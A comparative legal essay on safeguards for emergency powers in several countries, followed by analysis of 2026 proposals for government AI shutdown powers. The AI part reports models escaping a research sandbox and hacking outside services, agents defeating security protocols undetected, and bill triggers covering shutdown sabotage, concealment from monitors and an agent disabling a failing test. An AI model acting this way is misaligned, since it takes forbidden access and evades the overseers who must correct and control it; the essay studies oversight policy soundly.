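El Salvador's clause looks stronger on paper than South Korea's. In South Korea, martial law continues until the Assembly votes to end it, so it stays in force if members cannot meet. In El Salvador, a suspension of rights ends after 30 days unless the legislature votes to extend it. When the present emergency began, the constitution also required three-quarters of all members to approve suspending a detainee's right to a lawyer or the 72-hour limit on police detention. India's emergency clause has required only a two-thirds vote since 1978.

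El Salvador's legislature approved the emergency, the *régimen de excepción*, on 27 March 2022, after gangs had killed 87 people in three days. On 24 November 2026 it approved the 57th extension, which runs until 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026). The two previous extensions each passed with 57 votes out of 60. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, dominates the chamber, so a three-quarters rule does not prevent extensions.

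La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports that El Salvador's police and army have made more than 93,000 arrests under the emergency. India's government arrested or detained about 111,000 people in 1975–77, when India had roughly a hundred times as many inhabitants as El Salvador has now.

The emergency plainly had a cause in March 2022, but the official figures used to defend its extensions are evidence that the cause may no longer exist. By 24 September 2026 the country had recorded 1,212 days without a homicide since the emergency began, including 224 that year, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). That is about three-quarters of the days since March 2022 and more than four-fifths of those in 2026. In 2015, the murder rate had been 106.3 per 100,000 people.

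Supporters answer that the figures are low because of the emergency, and that gangs would regroup if it ended. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) describes the October extension as a way to preserve the security gains already made. Many Salvadorans agree, and voters re-elected Bukele by a very large margin in 2024. The fear of a relapse is reasonable, but this argument can justify an emergency forever, because it treats high violence as proof that the powers are needed and low violence as proof that they work. After more than four years, a legislature with this majority has also had plenty of time to write ordinary criminal laws and pay for judges to apply them. The emergency is therefore an abuse by prolongation, even though it is popular.

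No independent court was left to block the emergency either. In May 2021, on the first day of its term, the legislature that would later approve the emergency dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The monthly vote has not shortened the emergency so far, though it can keep a record of who supported it and might matter again if an election changed the majority.

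### Colombia: a court that must review everything

Colombia's Constitutional Court rules on emergency measures even if nobody sues. The president must send it every declaration of an emergency and every decree with the force of law issued under one. The Senate elects the Court's nine judges from lists drawn up by the president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State, so no president chooses most of them alone.

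The constitution provides for external war, for "internal commotion" (a grave disturbance of public order) and for economic, social or ecological emergencies. The Court tests a declaration in stages:

- **The facts.** The events must be real, must belong to the kind of emergency declared, and must be *sobrevinientes*, meaning sudden and unforeseen.
- **Their gravity.** They must seriously disturb the country or threaten people's rights.
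- **Ordinary powers.** The government must show that these are not enough.

The table shows how the Court has applied the tests since 2025. Some dates are those of the notice announcing the judgment.

| Emergency | Declared | Judgment | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed violence in Catatumbo | 24 January 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 95 days | Upheld in part |
| Budget shortfall | 22 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 108 days | Struck down |
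| Floods in the north | 11 February 2026 | 24 June 2026 | 133 days | Upheld in part, with conditions |
| Earthquake | August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | About three months | Upheld with limits |

Colombia's Congress refused to pass two bills to finance the budgets of President Gustavo Petro's government. The second was meant to raise 16.3 trillion pesos for 2026. Petro then declared an economic emergency, which allowed him to create taxes by decree. His government cited eight problems, including health spending, insecurity, unpaid court judgments, limits on borrowing and the failure of the two bills. It argued that together they made up an exceptional crisis, even if some were old.

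The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) rejects each of the government's eight grounds for declaring an emergency. The duty to spend more on health dated from a 2008 judgment. Insecurity fell under a different emergency regime, internal commotion. Congress's refusal to pass a bill was neither sudden nor unforeseeable, because a government that submits a bill knows Congress may reject it. The Court therefore did not consider whether the situation was grave enough or whether ordinary powers could have dealt with it.

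Most of the experts it consulted had reached the same view. One, Santiago Pardo Ramírez, calculated that the spending the government complained about was only 2.87% of the national budget. Another, Hugo Palacios Mejía, agreed that the public finances were in serious trouble but said this was not new.

The vote was six to two. Petro replied that "they want to strangle us because we are a different government", according to The Rio Times. The Court's other rulings make that claim hard to believe. It upheld most of his government's flood emergency and part of its Catatumbo emergency. It also upheld the earthquake emergency declared by his successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, but set limits on that too (El Espectador's *Corte Constitucional avala emergencia económica del gobierno tras el terremoto* (2026)). The Fundación para el Estado de Derecho, a Colombian rule-of-law foundation, had concluded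 in August that the earthquake met the constitutional requirements (Fundación para el Estado de Derecho's *La emergencia por el sismo cumple los requisitos constitucionales* (2026)).

In a later ruling, the Corte Constitucional (2026) held that the decree creating the taxes was invalid because the declaration it rested on had been struck down. Judicial review clearly restrained a government that wanted to continue.

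### How the Court dealt with its own slowness

Petro's declaration was for 30 days, and the final judgment came after 108 days. A government could therefore use the powers for the whole term and collect taxes for weeks afterwards before the judges ruled. Petro signed the decree on 22 December, during the Court's recess, which delayed the start of the judges' review until 10 January, according to Semana's *Estados de excepción le pone límites a la vacancia judicial* (2026).

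On 29 January the Court suspended the declaration until it could rule on it (Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 01* (2026)). Press reports cited by Colombia One describe this as the first time the Court had suspended an economic emergency. Two judges dissented, both nominated by Petro. The 30 days had already run out, but the suspension still mattered because the taxes were still in force.

Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad* calls the suspension arbitrary and without basis in law. It argues that emergency rules balance urgent action by the government against control by judges, and that judges upset this balance when they give themselves a new power. A court can overreach in a crisis, as a president can. But a review that always comes after the money has been collected gives little protection, and a favourable judgment could have given back everything the suspension took from the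 government. A law that set out when the Court may suspend a decree would meet most of Sur's objection.

The Court has since used the power more narrowly. On 29 April 2026 it suspended the second instalment of a wealth tax on companies, due on 4 May, but only for certain non-profit bodies and companies in liquidation (Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 18* (2026)). In September a panel of nine substitute judges limited the Court's recess when a government declares an emergency.

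### Narrowing an emergency without ending it

Colombia's Constitutional Court more often narrows an emergency declaration than strikes it down. The government declared an emergency in Catatumbo, a region on the Venezuelan border, after ELN guerrillas launched an offensive in January 2025. Within about a week, officials had confirmed 38 killings and counted more than 36,000 people driven from their homes, compared with 5,422 in all of 2024 (Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 14* (2025)). The declaration also cited long-standing problems such as coca growing. The Court upheld it only for the fighting, the attacks on civilians and former guerrillas, and the mass displacement (Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-148/25* (2025)). It then reviewed the individual emergency decrees and upheld one that restricted the movement of vehicles.

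The flood ruling of June 2026 went further. The government had declared an emergency in eight of Colombia's departments, the country's main regional units. The Court limited the emergency to the 181 municipalities where the disaster agency had recorded damage, plus any others that could prove damage (Corte Constitucional, *Comunicado 22*, 2026). It also excluded several problems that the floods had not caused, including the finances of electricity companies and the recovery of public land.

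It then sorted what a government may do after a disaster by how closely each measure relates to the crisis. A government may provide rescue, food and shelter, and make short-term repairs to basic services. It may rebuild only where it shows that the work is closely tied to those repairs. It may never take measures to solve a problem that existed before the disaster. This sorting helps judges catch a government that uses a genuine emergency for other ends.

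The Court was more lenient about money. Witnesses disagreed about whether ordinary funds would have been enough, and the Court let the government raise more. In return, the government had to keep the emergency funds in a separate account and explain in writing, for each area of spending, why ordinary funds would not be enough.

These conditions came more than three months after the 30-day emergency had ended, so they could affect only decrees still in force and money not yet spent. *La Corte Constitucional se prepara para decidir sobre la emergencia económica* (Barros, 2026) reports that the judges had debated a draft for a month and had until 25 June to decide. They ruled one day before that deadline.

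### Time limits: who has to ask whom?

In the United States, the president holds emergency powers and can extend them without Congress's approval. Most of these powers come from ordinary statutes. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four old declarations of emergency were still in force, the earliest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue.

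The act originally balanced this by letting Congress end an emergency through a concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and which the president cannot veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had overturned an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling also removed the basis for ending emergencies by concurrent resolution.

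In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's will, but the president can continue one by giving notice. In South Korea, a majority of all members of the National Assembly can require the president to lift martial law.

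President Donald Trump tested the amended rule in February 2019, when he declared an emergency to fund a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused him the money he wanted. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of two-thirds. Under the 1976 text, the emergency would have ended with the Senate's vote. Congress also voted to end the pandemic emergency in 2023, and that resolution took effect because President Joe Biden, who had planned to let the emergency expire a month later, signed it.

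The act also requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end. Congress has mostly ignored this requirement. In March 2025 the House even stopped the clock on resolutions to end the emergency behind Trump's first tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. It adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for those resolutions, which kept the deadline for a vote from arriving.

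More than forty national emergencies are in force in the United States. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage, and every president since has renewed it. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments or groups, which Congress has often supported, so the number overstates the abuse. Still, it shows that a yearly renewal deadline does little to end emergencies when presidents can so easily meet it.

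### The tariff ruling

In 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. He first cited drug trafficking and migration, then in April cited trade deficits to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

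The judges narrowed the powers but left the declarations in place. They did not decide whether a decades-old trade deficit could be an emergency, a question close to the one Colombia's Court answered in April about a budget deficit. The American approach avoids a dispute with the president over the facts, but it leaves the president free to declare the same emergency again and use any other power the law attaches to it.

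The ruling came more than ten months after the April tariffs, and importers had paid them throughout. Trump immediately turned to another statute, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15%. These expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. This limit is far stricter than the yearly one because the president can't extend it alone.

Colombia's constitution uses the same principle for internal commotion. A declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the president can extend it twice, for a total of at most 270 days. The second extension needs the Senate's approval. The Catatumbo emergency ended well before that limit, so it doesn't show that the limit works. The government prolonged a series of decrees issued under the emergency, and the Constitutional Court found that it had followed the required form. A limit on the declaration alone would not have ended those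 decrees, just as it would not have ended the measures de Gaulle kept in force in 1961.

### When did the safeguards hold?

**Independence from the executive** most clearly separates the safeguards that worked from those that failed. South Korea's Assembly had an opposition majority, while El Salvador's legislature has almost no opposition. El Salvador's voting rule was the stronger safeguard on paper, but that didn't change the result. Independence doesn't require hostility to the executive. Two of the six justices who ruled against Trump's tariffs were his own appointees. For a time limit to be independent, someone other than the person using the powers must agree to extend them.

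To check a government, a parliament or court must also be **able to meet**. Yoon's commanders understood this, since their orders concerned the number of members in the building. Petro's decree reached a court in recess, and Colombia has now changed its judges' holidays to deal with that problem. Protecting a parliament from soldiers is harder, but letting members vote from another place would at least make surrounding the building less useful.

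Speed matters most when the harm cannot be undone. Colombia's Court took 108 days to strike down an emergency that raised taxes, but a state can repay taxes. For a person in prison, the same delay would mean more than three months of detention that no judgment could undo. South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law less than three hours after it was declared. By morning, with the Assembly closed and its leaders under arrest, martial law might have been much harder to reverse. Where a full decision cannot come quickly, a power to suspend the measure can limit the harm in the meantime.

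**Obedience** to courts and legislatures is the condition that a constitution can do least to secure. American customs officers stopped collecting the emergency tariffs after the Supreme Court ruled, and Petro's taxes ended although he thought the judgment unjust. In Seoul, soldiers left the Assembly after it voted to end martial law, before Yoon had agreed to lift it. But a few weeks later his security service obeyed him and blocked the officers who came to arrest him.

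## What emergency powers over AI are being proposed, and with what safeguards?

Three proposals made in 2026, none of which is law, would let a government order the shutdown of an AI system in an emergency. In two of them, a bill in the US Congress and an amendment in the British Parliament, one member of the government would give the order. The order would have no end date, and the legislature would not have to confirm it. The third, a report to the governor of California, recommends a similar power for the state.

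### Why these powers are on the table

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated research environment. The models then hacked on their own into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). They were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

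Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote in *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September 2026, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had worked to defeat their makers' security protocols and to hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a poll of American adults taken after the summer's incidents. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

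### A shutdown under existing law

The US government had already shut down AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the case from an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

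The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, thinks it most likely relied on export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these rules the department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation normally required for new rules. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when and by what standard to use it.

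This was a bypass, because the government used an existing law as if it were an emergency power. A statute with a defined trigger and a way to challenge its use in court could be an improvement, but only if officials had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls as they are, so a government that could not meet the new law's conditions could still use those controls by sending a letter.

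### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they offer to others. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

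The government could give an emergency order once a "covered incident" had occurred. The term means any of the following, outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
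- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on deaths and damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control scenario is very broad and includes a system that alters operational rules without authorisation. It might cover a coding agent that switched off a failing test to finish a job, and it would cover one that took over the controls of a power station. The trigger would do little to distinguish between them. The main limit would be the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

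The exception for testing might also let a company argue that an escape during an experiment did not count. OpenAI's models began their escape in a research environment. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as taking place in a controlled environment, which an escaped model has left. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

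The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the decision. The president appoints all four officials. The secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, and so could change who was subject to the orders.

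An order could require a company to stop running a model, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, shut the model down completely or take other measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it could restore the model later. It would also have to warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the government would then verify this.

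The safeguards apply after the order:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress | Must cover the secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company; no deadline |
| Request for reconsideration | Company has 48 hours to ask the secretary; order stays in force |
| Secretary's answer | Due within five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Court review | Company may petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order |
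| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions, $2 million for other violations |

Reconsideration is a weak check because the official who gave the order also decides the request and can reject it by doing nothing. The court offers more protection, and the text does not make a company wait for the secretary's answer before going there. But the text sets no deadline for the judges and does not mention suspending an order while they decide, although federal appeals courts can generally do that. Only the company may bring this kind of challenge, so a hospital that relied on the model could not.

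The penalties would make it hard for a company to disobey an order while contesting it. At $20 million a day, 25 days of fines would equal the annual AI revenue of the smallest company covered.

As introduced, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, requires no vote of Congress, and does not oblige the secretary to check later whether the danger has passed. A company has 60 days from the order to go to court under the bill. If it fixed the fault in its model in the third month and the secretary still refused to lift the shutdown, that route would already be closed and the company would have to find another.

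Under the reporting rule, a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to tell the government. OpenAI's models were loose for four days, so a company could meet the deadline and still leave the secretary unaware of a similar incident until it was over.

Lieu introduced the bill in late July. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

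### California's recommendations

Newsom's September order told the state's Government Operations Agency only to study several changes to California's AI safety laws, including a requirement that the most advanced models have a kill switch. An independent organisation would regularly verify that the switch worked.

The agency's report, published on 18 November, went further than the September proposal, under which a company could have kept sole control of its own shutdown switch. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

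The summary's headline recommendations do not define an emergency or name the official who would give the order. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power over systems that state officials "deem dangerous". If the legislature adopted a test like that, the trigger would depend on an official's opinion, much as India's depended on whether the president was "satisfied". An official whom the governor could dismiss would also have little independence.

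The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker have since introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

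This is a plan for permanent regulation, although an emergency office would run it. Like West Germany's surveillance power of 1968, it would operate without a declared emergency. Companies would know the current cap in advance, whereas a shutdown order could come without warning. But a standing power has no natural end point when officials must give it up.

The report has no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework nationally, or at least treat it as a minimum.

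### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed emergency powers over AI in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other members signed it, including Conservatives, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent.

The amendment would not give ministers the power directly. It would allow later regulations to let the secretary of state, a senior minister, shut down a data centre or the AI systems it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

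- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life

All three conditions must be met, which makes this trigger much narrower than the American one. A court could also ask whether the minister's grounds were reasonable. But the definition covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so a model that escaped from a laboratory before its release might fall outside it.

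The power is broad. Many data centres serve more than one customer, so closing a whole site could cut off businesses with no connection to the AI system.

Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each house. The shutdown would not need either house's approval. The deadline still improves on the American bill, because ministers would have to defend their decision in public while the decision still mattered.

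The amendment provides for an application to the High Court when ministers use their enforcement powers, such as closing premises because an operator has broken the rules. The court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. The amendment provides no such route for challenging the original shutdown order, so an operator would have to seek ordinary judicial review.

The shutdown would have no expiry date. Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. That is sensible after an accident, but it puts the burden of ending the shutdown on the operator and does not require the minister to justify continuing it.

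### What the British government has done instead

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. The bill later went to the House of Lords, evidently without it, because ministers were still refusing such a power when Hale (2026) reported on the issue on 14 September. The article's headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes an argument that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

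That argument has some force. A British minister could close a data centre in Leeds but could not stop a model on servers in Texas from attacking British hospitals. Sobel draws the opposite conclusion from Britain's dependence on foreign technology, arguing that the country is not sovereign without a kill switch. Other governments were also growing wary of the US government's apparent control over AI models used around the world, and the secretary of state asked US diplomats to counter such talk. A national switch would be useful for controlling systems on British territory, but would fall well short of giving Britain control over the systems it depends on.

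In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It was also considering changes to the bill, such as provisions for identifying and reporting near misses. He did not propose a shutdown power, but he promised to consider proposals with members of parliament and technical experts while the bill was in the Lords.

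Better reporting would help a government that had a shutdown power, because a government cannot order a response to an incident it has not heard about. Reporting would not help much if a company knew of a serious incident and refused to act.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals on each part of an emergency clause. The California column covers only the governor's headline recommendations, and a dash marks a point those recommendations do not address.

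| Part | United States: AI Kill Switch Act | California: report to the governor | United Kingdom: Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency involving a dangerous model | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who declares | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting others | The state; no official named | Secretary of state |
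| Who confirms | Nobody | — | Nobody; ministers seek a debate in both houses |
| Time limit | None | — | None |
| Powers | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Immediate shutdown; caps on recursive self-improvement | Shutdown of AI systems or whole data centres |
| Who reviews | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | — | High Court for enforcement measures; ordinary judicial review for the shutdown order |
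| Who can end it | Text silent, so in effect the secretary or a court | — | Text silent, but the operator must meet conditions before restarting |
| Position in December 2026 | Introduced; lapses on 3 January | Recommendation; new governor promises legislation in January | Not adopted; bill in the House of Lords |

### The case for a shutdown power

Lieu mainly argues that AI systems can behave dangerously and even resist human intervention. He wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut them down. Moran presents the bill as a way to keep people in control of AI, which he thinks should keep advancing. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support it.

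Lieu also cited the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models in making his case. They are a good argument for a statute, because the government was already restricting models and the bill would at least give companies a defined trigger and a named court. Carl Otto Lenz made much the same argument for West Germany's emergency constitution in 1968.

Lieu's office points out that if a human had done what OpenAI's models did, it would be a felony. This shows the incident was serious, but not that the government needed to step in. A company can usually switch off its own model, and has good reasons to if the model is hacking other businesses. The case for a government order is strongest when a company disputes the danger or fears losing customers to a rival that keeps its model running.

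Newsom argues that Washington leaves AI companies to police themselves. California's proposal for independent testing at every stage of a model's development reflects the same concern. With outside testers, the state could base a shutdown on evidence that did not come from the company.

In Britain, Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it caused. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on the proposal, says the amendment might be the first law to define superintelligence. But the definition would have little practical effect, because it appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament and the shutdown power does not depend on it.

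### The case against

Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. This criticism applies most to California's headline recommendations. The American and British texts both name a decision-maker, but the American bill leaves much unclear about when a shutdown would be justified.

The trigger for emergency powers over AI is hard to write. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that refineries and chemical plants have long used systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions. Engineers can easily measure the pressure in a tank and agree on a limit beforehand, but deciding whether an AI system is pursuing an unintended goal requires interpretation, often in the middle of an incident.

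*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its general emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework covers prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of AI companies, which test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan tiers of safety measures in advance. If governments agreed on thresholds of this kind beforehand, officials would have less room to invent a reason for a shutdown.

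*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), a separate piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. The American bill partly addresses this concern by requiring that an incident has already happened. But several of its triggers require no harm, so this safeguard is weak unless officials and judges take proportionality seriously.

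A government might also use the power against a company for other reasons. Earlier in 2026 the administration tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. A government in a dispute with an AI company could threaten a shutdown to gain leverage, and a broad trigger would make that threat more credible.

Others argue that the switch itself would be dangerous. The law professor Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make that claim in the title of their Washington Examiner piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop calls systems with a mandatory switch "weak-by-design" and compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people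 exploit that access.

The comparison is only partly fair, as the CyberScoop piece acknowledges. The Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, whereas an attacker who seized a kill switch could cut off a service. The American bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no direct access to it. Companies can already turn off their models, so much of the risk exists now. The British amendment would create a new target, because an attacker might impersonate the minister on the secure channel that data centres would have to maintain.

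Even a proper shutdown could do a lot of damage if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Under the American bill, the secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. But the test for an actual order compares the response only with the incident, so the secretary would not expressly have to weigh the harm the shutdown itself might cause.

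A shutdown order might also fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control system quickly enough. Officials might not be able to find the machines it was running on, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

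Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. That criticism is too harsh on the texts considered here, since the American bill requires companies to build and maintain the means of shutdown, and Sobel's amendment would make data centres install equipment and hold regular exercises. But both measures depend on an operator who can still control the system, so they would be of little use against a model that had copied itself to machines the authorities could not find.

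## How far can the constitutional record guide AI emergency powers?

The argument for using the constitutional record to write AI law has three steps:

- Safeguards on emergency powers held or failed for reasons that we can identify.
- The same reasons would be present in an AI emergency.
- AI laws should therefore copy the safeguards that held, and leave out or repair those that failed.

The constitutional record is a good guide to how a shutdown order could outlast its purpose, but it is of little use for judging how quickly a government must be able to act. Published work covers only parts of this argument. Judgments without a named source are the author's own, and the worked example below is invented.

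The explanation for why some checks held and others failed has decent support. It risks being circular, since it is easy to call a court independent because it ruled against the government. The explanation avoids this problem in South Korea, Colombia and India, because South Korea's opposition majority, Colombia's rules for choosing judges and Gandhi's majority in 1975 were all visible before the crises. But the cases are few, and Germany's state of defence is untested.

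The record is also one-sided, since most of the cases involve governments that did too much or kept their powers too long. None of the French, Indian or Korean cases shows a vote or a court delaying the response to a real danger until it was too late, which is what people who worry about AI fear most.

### A shutdown that outlives the danger

Suppose a widely used AI model starts breaking into hospital networks. At hour 0 the government orders its developer to shut it down. By hour 72 engineers have fixed the fault and removed every stray copy, but the government keeps the order in force. The table shows when someone outside the executive would have to approve the order.

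It generously assumes that the incident meets each regime's trigger and that the regime's powers apply to the company. India's government would struggle to call the incident an armed rebellion, and the German rule requires an armed attack on federal territory.

| Regime | At hour 0 | When someone outside the executive must agree | Who could end the order after hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 16 in 1961 | President consults others, who cannot refuse | Never | President; perhaps a court, much later |
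| India, Article 352 in 1975 | President acts on the prime minister's advice | Within two months (about hour 1,460), by simple majority of both houses; never again | President |
| India, Article 352 after 1978 | Cabinet decides in writing | Within one month (about hour 730), by two-thirds of both houses; then every six months | President; Lok Sabha by simple majority |
| Germany, deemed declaration | The attack itself starts the state of defence | Never | Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent |
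| United States, AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security decides after consulting two officials | Never | Secretary; appeals court, if the company petitions by hour 1,440 |

Only the Indian clause ever requires anyone else's agreement. Even the stricter version lets the order run for about 27 days after the danger has passed. A tenth of the Lok Sabha's members could force an earlier sitting, but it might not take place for 14 days.

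In Germany, from hour 72, the opposition could ask the Constitutional Court to enforce the duty to end the emergency "without delay", but the opposition could not end the emergency itself while the government kept its majority.

The deadlines in the AI Kill Switch Act don't suit this example well. Under the House of Representatives bill, the company must ask for reconsideration by hour 48, a day before the danger ends. The secretary then has five days to reply, until hour 168 at the latest, and could take the repair into account. But a failure to reply counts as a refusal, and the bill doesn't provide for a second request once the danger has ended. The order was justified at hour 0, and a court might consider only that.

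Drafters of AI emergency powers can set shorter deadlines than the one-month and two-month periods in India's Article 352, which suit wars and rebellions but would be far too long for a crisis that lasts three days. South Korea's Assembly voted within three hours of a declaration, and the German parliament passed its 2008 bank rescue law in four days, so a legislature could vote on a shutdown within a week.

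### Does it matter that the target is a company?

In 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled that no court could order detainees' release. Courts might protect an AI company better, because it has lawyers, money and a public voice from the start of an emergency.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly bears this out. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which stops contractors using its models on defence contracts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the determination to 3 March and the first injunction to 26 March, 23 days later. In August a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

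A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, was much less sympathetic and in April refused to pause the designation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the judges as seeing only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic. They gave more weight to keeping judges out of decisions about how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The court upheld the designation on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act.

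The April ruling shows how the comparison with prisoners can work against a company. A judge who thinks only money is at stake has less reason to intervene quickly. A company may reach a court more easily than a detainee but have more trouble persuading it to suspend an order.

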